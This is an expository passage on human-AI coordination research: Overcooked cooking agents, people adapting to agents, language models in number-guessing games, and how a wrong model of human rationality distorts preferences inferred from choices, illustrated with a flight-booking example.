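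One way to tell whether an agent expected too much competence or a different convention is to give it a more capable partner. The problem should shrink if the agent merely expected too much competence, but a mismatch of convention should remain, because a skilled partner who goes clockwise still collides with an agent that goes anticlockwise. Strouse and colleagues did the reverse by pairing agents with untrained partners. Agents that had trained only with experts did reasonably well with unfamiliar self-play agents of varied skill, but their performance collapsed with untrained ones, so most of that collapse must be due to the partners' lack of skill.

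Researchers can test whether adaptation matters by having the same person and agent play repeatedly. If the score rises, at least one of them is learning, and if the agent's policy is fixed, it must be the person. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) reports a similar experiment with the game Overcooked. Pairs of people improved over successive games as they developed shared strategies, while the performance of human-AI pairs stayed roughly constant. But the division of work in the human-AI pairs did change, as people took on more of the deliveries and left the AI to fill the pots.

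Ignoring how people adapt to an agent can make its prospects look worse or better than they are. The self-play cooks did less badly with people than with clones because people adjusted to them. In the prisoner's dilemma, a program that relied on its victims giving in would have done worse than expected, because many students punished extortion.

### Language models in guessing games

A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, so it should capture far more about human conventions than DORA did. It might still predict that people will act more rationally than they do, perhaps because people write down good reasons more often than they act on them.

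The beauty contest game is a popular way to study such expectations. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If all players are rational and expect the others to be, they all choose 0. A player who expects others to stop reasoning earlier should usually choose a higher number. With three players, for example, if the others choose 20 and 60, a guess of 0 loses and a guess of 22 wins.

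*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) describes an experiment in which people played a three-player number-guessing contest against two language models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. Both models chose 50, which would hit the target exactly only if the other two players averaged 87.5. That would be a strange expectation of any players, rational or not, and the models had probably not worked through the game at all. The people, as the paper's title indicates, did expect rationality from their opponents. Both models are several generations old, so their guesses are only of historical interest.

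*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) includes a two-player version in which the language model plays the part of a person facing another person. With two players, the lower number always wins, so choosing 0 is at least as good as any other choice whatever the opponent does. A model could therefore choose 0 however rational it expects people to be, so this version can measure whether the model understands the game but not what it expects of people.

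Measuring the bias requires three numbers for the same game: what the model predicts people will choose, what they actually choose, and what a rational player would choose. A model overrates people if its prediction misses their actual choice in the direction of the rational one. The models were not asked to predict human choices in either guessing game, so the results don't show whether language models overrate people's rationality or whether newer models do so less. Better play by newer models would not show that they overrate people less, because a model that gets better at finding the rational answer could get worse at predicting people if it assumes that they find it too.

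### Preferences inferred from a wrong model of choice

So far the agent knew what its partner wanted. An assistant often has to infer this from the person's choices, and then a mistake about how people choose becomes a mistake about what they value. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, usually needs an explicit assumption about the link between the two. A common one is the Boltzmann choice rule:

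P(a) = exp(βU(a)) / Σ exp(βU(a′))

Here U(a) is the value of option a to the person, and a higher β means they pick the better option more reliably. LOQA's model of co-players has the same form.

Suppose a person chooses between a morning and an evening flight at the same price and takes the evening flight 73% of the time. For two options, the rule gives the difference in value as

U(evening) − U(morning) = ln(0.73/0.27) / β ≈ 1/β

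If U is in dollars and β is 0.02, the evening flight is worth $50 more to this person. An assistant that assumes β = 0.1 will conclude it is worth only $10 more, because such a reliable chooser would rarely take the morning flight if the difference were large. If the evening flight costs $30 extra, the assistant will book the morning one and leave the person $20 worse off. Overestimating people's rationality therefore makes their preferences look weaker than they are.

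This error divides every inferred difference by five, so the assistant still ranks the options and judges the trade-offs between them correctly. It causes harm when the assistant compares the inferred values with something measured in another way, such as a price, or with the preferences of another person whose β is different.

A bias towards particular options can cause a worse error. Suppose the person also tends to choose whichever flight is listed first, as if being first were worth $100. The evening flight is still worth $50 more to them, but they choose the morning flight 73% of the time when it is listed first. An assistant that knows the correct β but doesn't know about the order effect infers that the morning flight is worth $50 more. This reverses the person's actual preference, and seeing more such bookings makes the assistant more certain of the wrong answer.

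The assistant may also help produce the evidence that misleads it. If it lists the inferred favourite first, a person who once saw the morning flight at the top will keep seeing it there and keep choosing it. If the evening flight had come first, they would have chosen it 95% of the time, and the assistant would have inferred the right favourite but overestimated the strength of the preference at $150. Both outcomes are Berk-Nash equilibria, in which the agent acts on the hypothesis that best fits data its own behaviour helped to produce.

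Showing the flights in random order would break this cycle. Even if the assistant still ignored the order, it would see the evening flight chosen 61% of the time and infer a preference of about $23, which is too small but in the right direction. An assistant that analysed the two orders separately would infer −$50 and +$150 for the evening flight, which average to the correct $50.

How much error is tolerable depends on how one measures it. In this example, the order effect reverses the preference only if it is larger than the true difference between the flights. Someone who relies on the inferred favourite therefore never loses more than the size of the order effect, here $100 per booking, and a small bias can reverse only preferences that hardly matter. Small errors in the predicted probabilities offer no such protection:

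| Evening flight chosen | Inferred difference (β = 0.02) |
|---|---|
| 50% | $0 |
| 51% | $2 |
| 99% | $230 |
| 99.9% | $345 |
| 99.99% | $461 |

When the estimated probability of a choice is near 50%, an error of one percentage point changes the inferred preference by $2, but near certainty an error of less than one point changes it by over $100. A model can therefore predict a person's choices almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about how strong their preferences are. For the same reason, a finite record in which someone always chose the evening flight puts no upper limit on how much they prefer it.

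The problem becomes harder when a choice has delayed consequences, because the observer also needs to know how far ahead the person looks. Someone who always eats at the nearest café may dislike the better one across town, or may not think more than ten minutes ahead. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) and *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examine more generally how wrong assumptions about the way people choose affect inferred rewards.

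An observer can also mistake people's adaptation to a machine for a preference. The players who moved out of the corner in Cramped Room did so because the agent did not go around them. An observer who ignored this might conclude that they preferred to stand elsewhere.

### From games to assistants

None of these experiments involved an assistant in everyday use, and their scores should not be assumed to apply to one. When Jha and colleagues tested fictitious co-play and E3T agents trained in one kitchen on 100 new kitchens, the agents earned nothing, although the rules and the goal were the same. An Overcooked score also may not be a good measure of coordination in general. *OvercookedV2* (2025) argues that the original game is inadequate for benchmarking how well strangers coordinate, and introduces kitchens with several ingredients, changing recipes and a limited view.

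The goal is also simpler in these games, because both cooks want to deliver soup and the agent knows this from the start. Strouse and colleagues note that their method needs a known and fixed reward and does not teach an agent to infer what people want. An assistant might coordinate smoothly with someone while working towards the wrong goal.

DORA's problem probably matters less for assistants based on language models, because these models start from human text. Bakhtin and colleagues give language as the clearest example of a convention that self-play would miss, since agents that invented their own way of communicating would almost certainly not arrive at English. But the general conventions a model learns from human text do not include those of a particular office or family, and further training that rewards only results could pull the model away from human habits, as it did with the Diplomacy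 agents that started from human play.

The finding most likely to carry over to AI assistants is that a team can score well even when its AI agent is badly adapted to its human partner. People made up for the faults of cooking agents trained through self-play, changed roles when working with an AI, and gave the highest ratings to an agent that did not score highest. In the study by Strouse and colleagues, teams with two of the weaker agents delivered similar numbers of soups, but participants clearly preferred one of those agents. An assistant's task completion rate could likewise stay high because users have learned to phrase requests to suit it, check its work or avoid asking for some things.

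A company could test for this without knowing its users' true preferences. It could compare experienced users with new ones on the same tasks, since a large gap would suggest that users are doing much of the adapting. It could also randomise the order in which the assistant presents options, and ask the assistant to predict a user's next correction. Participants in the Overcooked studies typically played for about half an hour in one sitting, but people may use an assistant for months. That gives them much more time to adapt to its mistakes, and the assistant more opportunity to misread their adaptation as what they want.
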